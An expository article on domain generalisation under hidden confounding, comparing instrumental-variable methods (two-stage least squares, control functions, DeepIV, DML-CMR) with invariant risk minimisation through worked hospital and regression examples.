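# Instrumental variables and unobserved confounders in domain generalisation

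## Domains, hidden confounders and the error of ordinary prediction

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it works on a new source from which no data are available. A source, called a domain or environment, might be a hospital, a year or a style of image. Predictors often do well in their training domains but badly in new ones. One cause is an unobserved variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome, creating associations between them that hold in one domain but weaken or reverse in another. Since the late 2010s, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to address this confounding with instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate causal effects without an experiment.

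Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for measuring the cells in a blood sample. A classifier that sorted the cells of past patients did not carry over to new patients, whose measurements followed a different distribution, and collecting training data for every new patient was impractical. Muandet and colleagues later named the problem domain generalisation. Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and outcome Y. The predictor is trained on samples from several domains and must then work in another. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the analyst already has some data from the new domain, usually inputs without outcomes. A change of domain can sharply reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Torralba and Efros, cited by Zhou and colleagues,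 a classifier for pictures of people scored 99.6% on the image collection that supplied its training data and 11.8% on another.

Hospitals are a useful example of domains. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. The hospitals differ in their monitoring hardware, how readily their doctors prescribe certain drugs, whom they admit and which variables they record. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds that patients may be more seriously ill in one place than in another. Severity is hard to account for because much of it is never recorded. For example, a doctor may prescribe a stronger drug because a patient looks bad, but the database records only the drug.

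### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model lists, for each variable, an assignment that computes it from its direct causes and some independent noise. For a treatment X, an outcome Y and an unrecorded severity H, the form that Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, use is

H := ε_H

X := h₂(H, ε_X)

Y := f(X) + h₁(H, ε_Y)

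where the ε terms are independent noise. Severity appears in the assignments of both X and Y and nobody records it, which makes it a hidden confounder. The function f is the causal function: it describes how Y responds when somebody sets X from outside.

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a hospital that adopts a new prescribing protocol replaces the assignment of X but not the assignment of Y, which depends on physiology. Christiansen and colleagues require only that the model reproduce the training distribution and generate the test distributions through interventions; its other causal implications may be wrong.

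To see how this affects a predictor, suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30% for the severely ill and from 15% to 5% for the mildly ill. These risks are the same at three hospitals, which differ only in their mix of patients or in how they prescribe the drug.

| Hospital | Share severely ill | Severe / mild patients who get the drug | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
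|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 80% / 20% | 25% | 20% |
| East | 20% | 80% / 20% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| South | 50% | 50% / 50% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

In North, treated patients die more often than untreated ones because four in five of them are severely ill. A predictor fitted there will correctly rate treated patients as higher risk. In South, doctors prescribe without regard to severity, so treated patients die less often and the same predictor ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points, which matches the difference between treated and untreated patients only in South.

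The general reason fits on one line:

P(Y | X) = Σ_h P(Y | X, H = h) · P(H = h | X).

The first factor is the same in every hospital. The second depends, by Bayes' rule, on how common each level of severity is and on how doctors treat it, and either can differ between domains. Butler and colleagues describe the case of East, where a shift in the confounder's distribution changes P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) together, although every mechanism stays constant. South is an intervention on X, which, as Christiansen and colleagues note, leaves P(Y | X, H) unchanged but may well change P(Y | X).

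### Why correcting the inputs does not help

Much of the older work on domain generalisation assumes covariate shift, meaning that P(X) differs between domains but P(Y | X) does not. This assumption is sound if the unobserved variable affects only the inputs, but it is no longer guaranteed to hold if the variable also affects the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) set out these cases in *When Shift Happens*. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, think the assumption rarely holds in practice and attribute its failure to unobserved confounders.

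The standard correction under covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training example by the ratio of its input's probability in the new domain to its probability in the old one. This does not correct the predictor's error in the move from North to South. Both hospitals treat exactly half of their patients, so P(X) is identical, every weight equals 1, and the predictor stays the same.

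A more ambitious remedy transforms the inputs until their distributions match across domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In the source domain, X is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the target domain, X is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies both domains perfectly. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes both uniform between 0 and 1, but the source label is now 1 above 1/2 and the target label is 1 below it. Any classifier that uses the transformed inputs is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other at each point, so its two error rates sum to 1. This example has no confounder, and the matching alone causes the error. With a confounder, P(Y |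 X) differs between domains even before the inputs are transformed.

How often P(Y | X) shifts in real data is harder to establish. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), such shifts are prevalent in tabular data, which fits the intuition that tables omit relevant variables. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight tabular benchmarks, including hospital readmission, by mutual information with the domain label, which is zero when a distribution is the same in every domain. All their estimates are above zero. For readmission they report 0.10 for the shift in P(X) and 2.03 for the shift in P(Y | X), but the second figure is inconsistent with their other estimates. By the chain rule, the shifts in P(X) and P(Y | X) must have the same sum as the shifts in P(Y) and P(X | Y). Their estimates for the last two are 0.068 and 0.107, which leaves about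 0.08 for P(Y | X). So P(Y | X) does seem to shift, but by roughly as much as P(X) rather than twenty times as much.

Reddy and colleagues read the shifts as a sign of hidden confounding, but Butler and colleagues point out that a changed causal mechanism or a biased selection of cases produces the same statistical pattern. Receipt of food stamps, another of the eight benchmarks, depends on eligibility rules that differ from state to state, which looks more like a change in how the outcome is assigned than like a confounder.

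### A running example

Two sources of variation are enough to put numbers on the problem. Let A and H be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = A + H,  Y = X + H.

The variable A is an outside influence, such as a hospital's prescribing policy, that the analyst observes in training. H is hidden, and the causal coefficient of X is 1. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly richer model with the same structure, adding extra noise and a stronger confounder. The predictor is bX for some number b. A new domain may change the distribution of A, but it does not change H, its independence from A or either equation.

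The residual, meaning the outcome minus the prediction, is

Y − bX = (1 − b)X + H = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H.

Square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because H has mean 0 and is independent of A. Writing s for the mean square of A in the test domain, the risk (the expected squared error) is

risk = (1 − b)²s + (2 − b)².

In training, s = 1. Least squares, the ordinary regression that minimises the average squared error on the training data, sets the derivative of the risk to zero, which gives b − 1 = 2 − b and so b = 1.5. The training risk is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 for the causal coefficient b = 1. The least-squares coefficient exceeds the causal one by 0.5, which is the covariance of X and H divided by the variance of X. Yuan and colleagues derive this bias for linear models of this kind. The bias makes the coefficient wrong as an estimate of X's effect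 on Y, but it helps to predict Y because a high X is evidence of a high H, and H raises Y.

The usefulness depends on s. When A varies more, a high X is weaker evidence about H, and the best coefficient falls towards 1.

| s in the test domain | Risk of least squares (b = 1.5) | Risk of the causal coefficient (b = 1) | Best b for that domain | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
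| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The two risks are equal when 0.25s + 0.25 = 1, which gives s = 3. Below s = 3 least squares predicts better, but at s = 9 its risk is two and a half times that of the causal coefficient. The best b for a given s is (s + 2)/(s + 1), and if A and H are normally distributed, this is also the slope of the mean of Y given X. P(Y | X) therefore changes whenever s does, even though the equation for Y stays the same.

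The predictor leaves out A, although in this model H = X − A, so 2X − A would predict Y without error. Using A would require its value in the new domain, on the same scale as before. If A is a hospital's identity, a new hospital has no fitted coefficient. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Boosted Control Functions* that adding such a variable to the inputs does not help in domains absent from the training data.

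Unlabelled inputs from the new domain would help too. The mean square of X there is s + 1, so an analyst who knew the rest of the model could work out s and use the best b. Reddy and colleagues do something similar in a simulation where Y rises with X inside every domain but the pooled regression line slopes downwards. Giving the regression each domain's summary statistics of X makes the slope positive again. They conclude that predictors should learn relationships specific to each domain instead of relying on invariant ones alone. In domain generalisation proper, though, the analyst has to choose a predictor without those inputs.

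### Worst-case risk

Without knowing s, the analyst needs some other way to compare predictors. Zhou and colleagues list two in common use: the average error over held-out domains, and the largest. Researchers in causal inference mostly prefer the largest. For a set 𝒫 of possible test distributions, the worst-case risk of a predictor f is

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²],

the largest expected squared error that any distribution in the set can produce. For a sepsis model, 𝒫 might hold every hospital whose prescribing departs from the training hospitals' by no more than a stated amount.

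Which coefficient has the lowest worst-case risk depends on 𝒫. If s can be anything up to 9, the worst-case risk is 2.5 for least squares, 1 for the causal coefficient and 0.9 for b = 1.1. If s cannot exceed 2, least squares beats the causal coefficient in every domain in the set. With no limit on s, any b other than 1 has an infinite worst-case risk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard unlimited shifts as rarely realistic and the causal coefficient as often too conservative for prediction, which seems fair as long as one can estimate roughly how large the shifts will be.

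These comparisons keep the distribution of H fixed. If the new hospital's patients vary more in severity, so that the mean square of H rises from 1 to 4 while s stays at 1, the risk becomes (1 − b)² + 4(2 − b)². This is 1.25 for least squares and 4 for the causal coefficient. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, treat the causal and correlation-based solutions as optimal under different shifts.

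The instrumental-variable method uses the values of A recorded in training to find the coefficient b that makes the residual uncorrelated with A. The residual contains the term (1 − b)A, so b must be 1. The resulting predictor is less accurate in training than least squares, which benefits from the confounder there, but its risk stays at 1 however far A moves.

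## Instrumental variables, and when a domain can serve as one

An instrument is an observed variable that changes X for reasons unrelated to the hidden confounder, as A does in the running example. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, explain the idea with air fares. Fares and ticket sales both rise when a big conference comes to town, so a regression of sales on price can suggest that higher fares increase sales. Fuel prices also affect fares, but they don't affect how many people want to fly. If sales fall when fuel prices rise, the higher fares must be the reason.

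Write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ε, where ε contains the hidden confounder and has mean 0. A variable Z is an instrument if it meets three conditions:

- Relevance: the distribution of X changes with Z.
- Exclusion: Z does not enter the equation for Y, so it can affect Y only through X.
- Independence: Z is independent of the hidden confounder and of the other noise in ε. Hartford and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough when the error is additive, namely that ε has the same mean at every value of Z.

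To use domains as an instrument, the analyst lets Z be the domain label. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) does the reverse, splitting the data into two domains by the value of a binary instrument. It permits any split that does not depend on Y, on anything Y affects, or on the hidden variables. Hospitals that receive patients according to their address might qualify, but an intensive-care ward and a general ward would not, because doctors choose between them by how ill the patient is.

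### What the conditions require of a hospital

Take the drug from the earlier table, which lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, and add a hospital called West. It has the same mix of patients as North but treats 90% of the severely ill and 50% of the mildly ill. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about severity and sees only these totals:

| Hospital | Share severely ill (hidden) | Share treated | Deaths among all patients |
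|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| West | 50% | 70% | 20.5% |
| South | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| East | 20% | 32% | 16.8% |

If two hospitals differ only in the share of patients they give the drug, the difference in their death rates divided by the difference in those shares gives the drug's effect. West's share is 20 percentage points higher than North's, and its death rate is 2 points lower. The ratio is −2/20, which correctly implies that the drug lowers a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

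South and North fail the relevance condition. South treats fewer of the severely ill than North does and more of the mildly ill, and the two differences cancel. The numerator and denominator are both 0. In the simulations in *Instrumental variable analysis to estimate treatment effects*, hospitals without a treatment preference of their own also gave estimates that were only noise.

East violates independence because its patients are less ill. Comparing it with North gives 5.7/18, as if the drug raised the risk of death by 32 points. Exclusion would fail if West also had better nurses, whose care lowered every patient's risk by a further 4 points. Its death rate would then be 16.5%, and the comparison with North would give −6/20, three times the true effect.

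Moler-Zapata, Grieve and colleagues (2022), in *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity*, studied emergency surgery for appendicitis, diverticular disease and hernia in more than 500,000 patients at 175 English hospitals. Their instrument was the share of eligible emergency patients on whom the hospital had operated in the previous 12 months. They measured its relevance and found it strong, but they describe exclusion and independence as untestable. Exclusion would fail if hospitals that operate more also give better postoperative care. They thought this unlikely, but still adjusted for each hospital's past mortality and readmission rates. They also checked whether patients' recorded characteristics differed across levels of the instrument, since an imbalance would suggest that unrecorded characteristics might differ too.

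That instrument is one measured feature of a hospital. Using the hospital label itself as the instrument requires a stronger assumption, because the label stands for everything that differs between hospitals, including nursing, equipment and how staff record deaths. All of these differences must affect Y only through X, or not at all.

The calculation also assumes that the drug helps every patient equally. Moler-Zapata and colleagues point out that if the benefit depends on unrecorded characteristics, the usual instrumental-variable estimate is an average over only the patients whose treatment depends on the hospital's policy. The estimate then also requires that a hospital with a greater tendency to treat is at least as likely to treat any given patient as a hospital with a lesser tendency. The model Y = f(X) + ε assumes there are no such differences in benefit.

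### The moment condition and two-stage least squares

At the causal function, the residual Y − f(X) is just ε. Since ε is independent of Z and has mean 0,

E[(Y − f(X))Z] = E[ε]·E[Z] = 0.

This is the moment condition, and an estimator looks for a function that satisfies it. In the running example Z is A, the predictor is bX and the residual is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. Multiplying by A and averaging gives

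(1 − b)E[A²] + (2 − b)E[AH] = 1 − b,

because A has variance 1 and is independent of H. The condition holds only at b = 1, the causal coefficient.

Two-stage least squares reaches the same answer with two ordinary regressions (Londschien, 2025, *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*). The first stage regresses X on the instrument, and the second regresses Y on the fitted values from the first. In the running example, X = A + H, so the fitted value is A, which does not include H. The outcome is Y = A + 2H, and regressing it on A gives a slope of 1.

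With domain labels, the method works on averages. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, write its objective for a single input as

E[(E[Y − bX | Z])²],

which takes the mean residual in each domain, squares it, and averages over domains. Least squares squares each residual before averaging. In the running example the mean residual given A is (1 − b)A, so the objective is (1 − b)², whereas the training risk is (1 − b)² + (2 − b)². The extra term, (2 − b)², is the one that rewards a predictor for exploiting the confounder. Two-stage least squares drops it because H averages out at each value of A.

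### How many coefficients the domains can determine

Suppose X has p components and f is linear with coefficient vector β. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments*, turn k domains into k − 1 instruments, each of which marks one domain and has mean 0. The last domain needs no column of its own, since a case outside all the others must belong to it. For a candidate b, the moment condition becomes

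E[Z(Y − Xᵀb)] = E[ZXᵀ](β − b) = 0.

It has the single solution b = β exactly when the matrix E[ZXᵀ] has rank p, which is called the rank condition. The matrix has k − 1 rows, so k domains can determine at most k − 1 coefficients, and fewer if the domain means of X vary along fewer directions. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, put the limit at m parameters for an instrument with m values. The two limits agree when f includes a constant, because the constant is one of the m parameters.

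Nine intensive-care databases therefore supply eight contrasts, while a patient's record may contain hundreds of measurements. Trying to satisfy exclusion can also make the rank condition harder to meet. An analyst who worries that nursing affects the outcome directly can measure it and add it to X, but each added input needs another contrast. Gnecco and colleagues think it is often infeasible to find enough valid instruments for many inputs, and they designed boosted control functions to give a predictor that does not need that many.

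Even a single input can have too few domains if f may curve. Let A take only the values 1 and −1, so that there are two domains. The mean of X² is then 2 in both. For any number c, the function

f(x) = x + c(x² − 2)

leaves a residual with mean 0 in each domain, so the moment condition cannot distinguish the straight line from any of these parabolas.

Requiring the residual to have the same distribution in every domain, not just the same mean, can identify the causal function. If H is normal, the variance of the residual is (1 − 2c)² + 2c² in one domain and (1 + 2c)² + 2c² in the other, and these are equal only at c = 0. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that this independence restriction identifies the causal function whenever the moment condition does, and in some cases where the moment condition does not. The restriction requires Z and ε to be fully independent, which analysts usually already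 assume when they draw the causal graph.

### Nonlinear functions

With no assumed form for f, take the mean of Y = f(X) + ε at each value of Z. The error drops out, which leaves

E[Y | Z] = E[f(X) | Z] = ∫ f(x) p(x | Z) dx.

We can estimate E[Y | Z] and p(x | Z) from the data, and the unknown is f, the function inside the integral. Solving for f is difficult because the integral averages it over the inputs that occur at a given Z. This smooths out fine detail in f, and recovering that detail also amplifies the noise in the estimates.

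The running example shows how severe this is. If A and H are normal, adding the wave sin(4x) to f changes predictions by as much as 1. But given A, the input X is normal with mean A and variance 1, so the average of the wave is e⁻⁸ sin(4A), which never exceeds 0.00034. Detecting that difference in the mean of Y would take hundreds of millions of observations. Shao, Soleymani and colleagues (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions*, measure the problem by the largest possible ratio of the root mean square error in f to that in E[f(X) | Z]. For this wave the ratio is nearly 3,000, and it grows without limit for faster waves. Estimators have to rule out or penalise such functions, which introduces bias if the causal function does have fine detail.

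A control function avoids the inversion. The analyst regresses X on Z as before but keeps the residual V instead of the fitted value, then regresses Y on both X and V. In the running example, V = X − A = H, so the residual recovers the confounder. Since Y = X + V, the coefficient of X is 1. When f is nonlinear, the second regression fits Y = f(X) + λ(V) for some function λ, so f is estimated directly rather than from an average.

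According to *Control Function Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Causal Effect Models* (Guo and Small, 2016), the control function and two-stage least squares give identical estimates when the effect of X is linear. When it is nonlinear, the control function can be more than ten times as efficient, but it needs more assumptions. In Guo and Small's version, V and ε must be independent of the instrument, and the mean of ε must be linear in V. If these assumptions fail, the control function may converge to the wrong answer where two-stage least squares would not. The more general versions in *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) typically require that the analyst can recover a single unobserved variable from X and Z. This is impossible when X is whether a patient takes a drug and the unobserved variable is severity, because a continuous severity cannot be recovered from only two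 values of X.

V depends on Z, so V, like A, does not help in a new hospital. The analyst uses V only in training and predicts with f.

### From DeepIV to current estimators

Classical nonparametric methods built f from a fixed list of functions, such as polynomials, and became unmanageable with more than a few inputs. Hartford and colleagues' DeepIV uses a neural network for each stage. The first learns the distribution of X given Z, as a mixture of normal distributions if X is continuous. The second learns f by minimising the squared difference between Y and the average of f over that distribution. *The Variational Method of Moments* (2020) describes Kernel IV, a 2019 method that uses kernel ridge regression in both stages. Kernel ridge regression is a penalised linear regression on an implicit, possibly infinite set of features. *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable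 Analysis* (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) introduced DeepGMM, which works from the moment condition instead. One network represents f and is trained to reduce the correlation between the residual and a function of Z, while a second network represents that function and is trained to increase the correlation. Shao and colleagues warn that such adversarial training can be unstable.

Their own method, DML-CMR, addresses a weakness of two-stage estimators: errors in the first stage carry over into the second. It estimates both E[Y | Z] and E[f(X) | Z] and chooses f to minimise the squared difference between them. The two are equal when f is the causal function, so small errors in either estimate change the squared difference only to second order. The method also splits the data so that no observation is used in both stages at once. Shao and colleagues give a theorem that the error shrinks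 in proportion to 1/√N for a sample of size N. It requires the average squared difference to have a non-zero derivative at the true parameters. But the average reaches its minimum of 0 there, so its derivative is 0, and the theorem as stated does not cover the method. Their experiments are better evidence. Over 20 runs per method, they report lower errors than DeepIV, kernel IV and DeepGMM on simulated ticket sales and on data adapted from real sources.

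*Conditional Diffusion for Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2026) keeps the two stages but learns the joint distribution of X and Y given Z with a diffusion model. It estimates quantiles of the outcome rather than means. These advances help with complicated functions and large inputs, but they all assume the instrument is valid.

### Weak instruments and small violations

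An instrument that barely changes X is weak. Two-stage least squares then gives unstable estimates that are biased towards the least-squares estimate, because the first stage fits some of the noise in X, and that noise contains the confounder. Using many small domains makes this worse. With only one patient per hospital, the fitted value is X itself, so the two estimates are identical.

The usual check for a weak instrument is the first-stage F-statistic, which compares the variation in X that the instrument explains with the variation it doesn't. Londschien traces the common rule that F should exceed 10 to a 1997 result by Staiger and Stock for one instrument and one input. Above that level, the bias is at most 10% of the bias of least squares, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value at least 85% of the time. An alternative is the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains valid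 however weak the instrument is. For each candidate b, it tests whether Y − bX still varies with the instrument.

In the running example, let X = pA + H, so that p sets the strength of the instrument. With n independent observations, F is roughly np², so when p = 0.1, F reaches 10 at about 1,000 observations. Patients in the same hospital don't count as independent observations if they all share one value of A, so Moler-Zapata and colleagues used a test that allows for clustering.

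More data cannot repair a failure of exclusion. Suppose A also affects the outcome directly, so that Y = X + dA + H. The moment condition becomes

E[(Y − bX)A] = p + d − bp = 0,

which gives b = 1 + d/p. The direct effect d enters the estimate divided by the strength p. The table shows the result for d = 0.1, together with the least-squares coefficient, which is 1 + (1 + dp)/(1 + p²).

| Strength p | Instrumental-variable estimate | Least-squares estimate | Causal coefficient |
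|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.84 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.00 | 1 |

For positive d and p, the instrument does worse than least squares when d exceeds p. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) also warns that weakness and invalidity make each other worse. With a larger sample, "the estimator becomes confidently wrong" (*Beyond the Illusion of Power*, 2026), because the confidence interval only narrows around the wrong value.

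A model with the wrong causal coefficient can still predict well. At b = 1 + d/p the residual does not contain A, so the risk still does not depend on how far A moves, provided that A keeps affecting X and Y as it did in training. Gnecco and colleagues allow some direct effects for this reason. But if something else shifts X by an amount w, the prediction is off by a further (d/p)w.

### What over-identification tests can detect

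When there are more instruments than coefficients, the analyst can check whether the instruments give consistent estimates. For example, with three hospitals and one treatment, each of the three pairs of hospitals gives an estimate of the treatment's effect. If the model is right, these estimates should differ only by chance. The Sargan–Hansen test, or J-test, summarises the differences between them in a single statistic. The test cannot be used with one instrument and one coefficient, because there is only one estimate.

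The test cannot detect a violation that is proportional to the share of patients each hospital treats. Suppose that for every additional 20 percentage points of patients a hospital treats, its nursing lowers the risk of death by a further 4 points. Every pair of hospitals then gives the same estimated effect, −30 points instead of −10. This is plausible, since a well-funded hospital may both treat more patients and nurse them better. Even when the instruments disagree, the test may miss it. In simulations with invalid instruments, *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024) found that over-identification tests rejected less often than its own test in most cases.

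A rejection doesn't show what caused it, either. *Optimal Instrument Selection using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) notes that the Sargan test can indicate that at least one instrument is invalid, but not which one. The test may also reject because a straight line was fitted to a curved f. And when instruments are weak, the J-test can reject valid ones far too often. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) re-examined a standard model of household consumption and concluded that many published rejections probably reflect this flaw rather than invalid instruments. The test is therefore most useful when there are several strong instruments whose likely violations have different causes.

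### The argument in four premises

The instrumental-variable route to domain generalisation recommends predicting in a new domain with the function that the instrument conditions single out in training. The recommendation depends on four premises:

1. The training domains, or some measured feature of them, meet the instrument conditions.
2. They vary X enough to determine the causal function.
3. The causal function, as estimated, extends to the inputs of the test domain.
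4. Among the available predictors, the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk over the test distributions that the analyst expects.

The first two premises concern the training data. Relevance and rank can be measured there, but judging exclusion and independence mostly requires knowing how the domains came to differ. If the domains are valid instruments but too few, as with the parabolas above, many functions satisfy the conditions, and choosing among them requires some other justification.

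The third premise matters because a large shift moves X beyond the training data. In the running example, X has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in training but about 5.1 when s = 25. Gnecco and colleagues assume either that test inputs stay where training inputs can occur, or that any two candidate functions that agree on the training inputs also agree on the test inputs. Straight lines satisfy the second assumption, but neural networks in general do not, since two of them can agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere.

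The fourth premise can fail even if the analyst knows f exactly. In the running example, least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient when A varies little or when the confounder varies much more than in training.

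## Invariant risk minimisation under hidden confounding

Machine-learning researchers more often use training domains without reference to instruments. They look for a single predictor that is the best available in every domain, reasoning that a relation that never changes probably reflects how the outcome comes about. This approach works for some kinds of hidden confounder, but not for one that affects a cause of the outcome, as H does in the running example.

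### Invariant causal prediction

The idea goes back to *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, in which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen try to find the direct causes of Y among many observed inputs. They assume that some set S of inputs satisfies

Y = μ + X_S·γ + ε

with the same μ and γ in every domain. The noise ε must have the same distribution in every domain and be independent of the inputs in S. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no domain changes the equation for Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and those causes.

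The method tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether one regression fits all domains. It then reports the inputs common to all accepted subsets. If each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the reported inputs are all causes. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the domains. However, the method often reports nothing. With a single domain, for example, the empty set passes, so the accepted subsets have no input in common. Each added input also doubles the number of subsets to test.

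Suppose that in the running example each hospital holds A at a fixed value a. Within a hospital H = X − a, so Y = 2X − a. The constant differs between hospitals, although the slope does not, so the set containing X fails. The empty set fails too, because the mean of Y is a. These failures correctly show that the method's assumption is wrong, but they leave the analyst without a predictor. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) warns that when confounding shows up less clearly, the method can select non-causal inputs or discard causal ones. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that drops the independence requirement and compares only the distribution of the residual across domains. The causal coefficient passes that test here, since Y − X = H.

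### From observed causes to learned features

Testing subsets makes sense when the inputs are quantities such as drug doses, but not when they are pixels, because no single pixel is a cause that a subset test could find. The method therefore has to learn the useful features as well. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from another have green backgrounds, we can tell from the difference that the background is an unreliable guide.

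Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, therefore splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final function w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the risk in domain e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every training domain e.

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation in each domain. With squared error, the constraint requires the mean of Y at each value of Φ(X) to be the same in all domains where that value occurs.

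Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the outcome:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1,

where X₁ also has variance σ². They set σ² to 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, so no single regression is best in both. A regression on X₁ alone has a slope of 1 in both, and IRM keeps X₁ and drops X₂. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the same kind of example to argue that the search for invariance recovers the process that generates Y. It does so here, but the example has no hidden confounder.

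The two-level problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with a simpler objective called IRMv1. It treats the whole network as the representation, f = Φ, and fixes w at the number 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero in a domain when no slight scaling of the predictions, up or down, would reduce the error there. The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy. For squared error the penalty vanishes exactly when

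E_e[(Y − f(X))·f(X)] = 0 in every domain e,

which means that the residual is uncorrelated with the prediction, or more exactly that their product averages to zero.

### The coloured digits

The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label each image 0 if the digit is below 5 and 1 otherwise, then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour the images red or green to match the label, except for 20% of the images in one training domain and 10% in the other. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, so colour predicts the label better in training. In the test domain, colour mismatches the label 90% of the time.

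| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1's accuracy comes within about 6 points of that of a network that never saw the colours. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by accuracy in the test domain, and those for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random and trained with squared error, IRMv1 still did much better. But when they chose among the IRMv1 networks by the training objective alone, the test error was higher than if they had always predicted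 zero.

### Which confounders the theorem allows

The coloured digits contain no hidden confounder, since the colour depends on the label. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues allows one, within limits. It assumes

Y = C·γ + ε,

where C stands for the causal features and ε has mean 0 in every domain and is independent of C. The observed input X is a linear mixture of C and other features, and those other features may be correlated with ε in any way.

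The theorem can therefore still apply when a hidden variable affects both the outcome and a non-causal feature. Suppose severity affects both a patient's risk of death and how often nurses take a blood pressure reading, and that the readings themselves have no effect on survival. If doctors prescribe the drug without regard to severity, as at South hospital, the theorem applies, and IRM can learn to ignore the number of readings if its relation to severity differs between hospitals. At North hospital, doctors give the drug mainly to the severely ill. Severity, which is part of ε, is then correlated with the drug, a cause of the outcome, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply if one hospital's patients are more severely ill on average, because ε would not have mean 0 there.

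Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations that break the assumption, with a hidden variable affecting the causes, the outcome and the outcome's effects. IRM's coefficients were closer to the causal ones than those of least squares or invariant causal prediction. But least squares is also biased in these simulations because it uses effects of the outcome as inputs, so IRM can beat it without removing the bias from confounding. Bellot and van der Schaar compared coefficients with and without a hidden confounder. IRM's coefficients were close to the causal values without the confounder, but when it was present, both IRM and ordinary training gave biased coefficients.

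### The two requirements side by side

IRM and the instrumental-variable method both impose a condition on the residual in each domain:

- IRM, in its IRMv1 form: E_e[(Y − f(X))·f(X)] = 0.
- Instrument, with domains as its values: E_e[Y − f(X)] = 0.

If the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the causes, the causal function meets both the instrument condition and the IRM condition. If a hidden variable affects both a cause and the outcome, the causal function still meets the instrument condition, provided the domains are valid instruments, but it generally fails the IRM condition.

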